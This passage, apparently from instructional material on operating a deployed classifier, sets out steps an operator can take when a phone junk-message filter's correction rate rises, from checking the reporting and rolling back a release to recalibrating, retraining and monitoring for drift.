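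Suppose the phone classifier's correction rate across all 100,000 phones rises from 5% to 8%. This rise is about 40 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The operator can then go through the following steps, starting with the causes quickest to check and the responses easiest to undo.

1. **Check the reporting.** If different users are taking part, or a redesign has made the correction button easier to find, the classifier may be working as before. The operator should leave it alone, correct the comparison and continue watching.
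2. **Roll back a faulty release.** If the rise is confined to phones with the new version, the operator should restore the old one. This is quick and reversible, so strong suspicion is enough. If the rate on those phones returns to 5%, the release was almost certainly the cause.
3. **Repair a broken pipeline.** If the phones report many malformed messages, the engineers should fix the fault before they consider retraining.
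4. **Measure the harm.** If volunteers' labels show that the error rate is still 10%, users are probably just correcting more of the errors, and the operator can continue watching. If it has risen to 16%, the classifier needs a change.
5. **Recalibrate after label shift.** If junk has risen from 10% to 20% of messages but each class looks the same as before, the operator can adjust the scores without retraining. The odds of junk were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 4, so each message's odds increase by a factor of 2.25. This accounts for the rise from 40% to 60% in the earlier example.
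6. **Retrain after a lasting change in the messages or the correct answers.** If fraudsters now copy courier notices, the classifier needs new labelled examples. The operator should test the new model on both old and recent messages, then release it to a random tenth of phones and compare correction rates.
7. **Restrict use while a serious problem remains.** Until the new model is ready, the app could leave courier notices in the inbox with a warning instead of sorting them automatically. The same applies if the harm is clear but the cause is still unknown.

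After a successful change, the operator may need a new reference period but should keep the old one as a second comparison. With a tolerance of one percentage point, an operator who reset the reference after every rise of 0.75 points would get no alarm while the correction rate rose from 5% to 8% in four steps.
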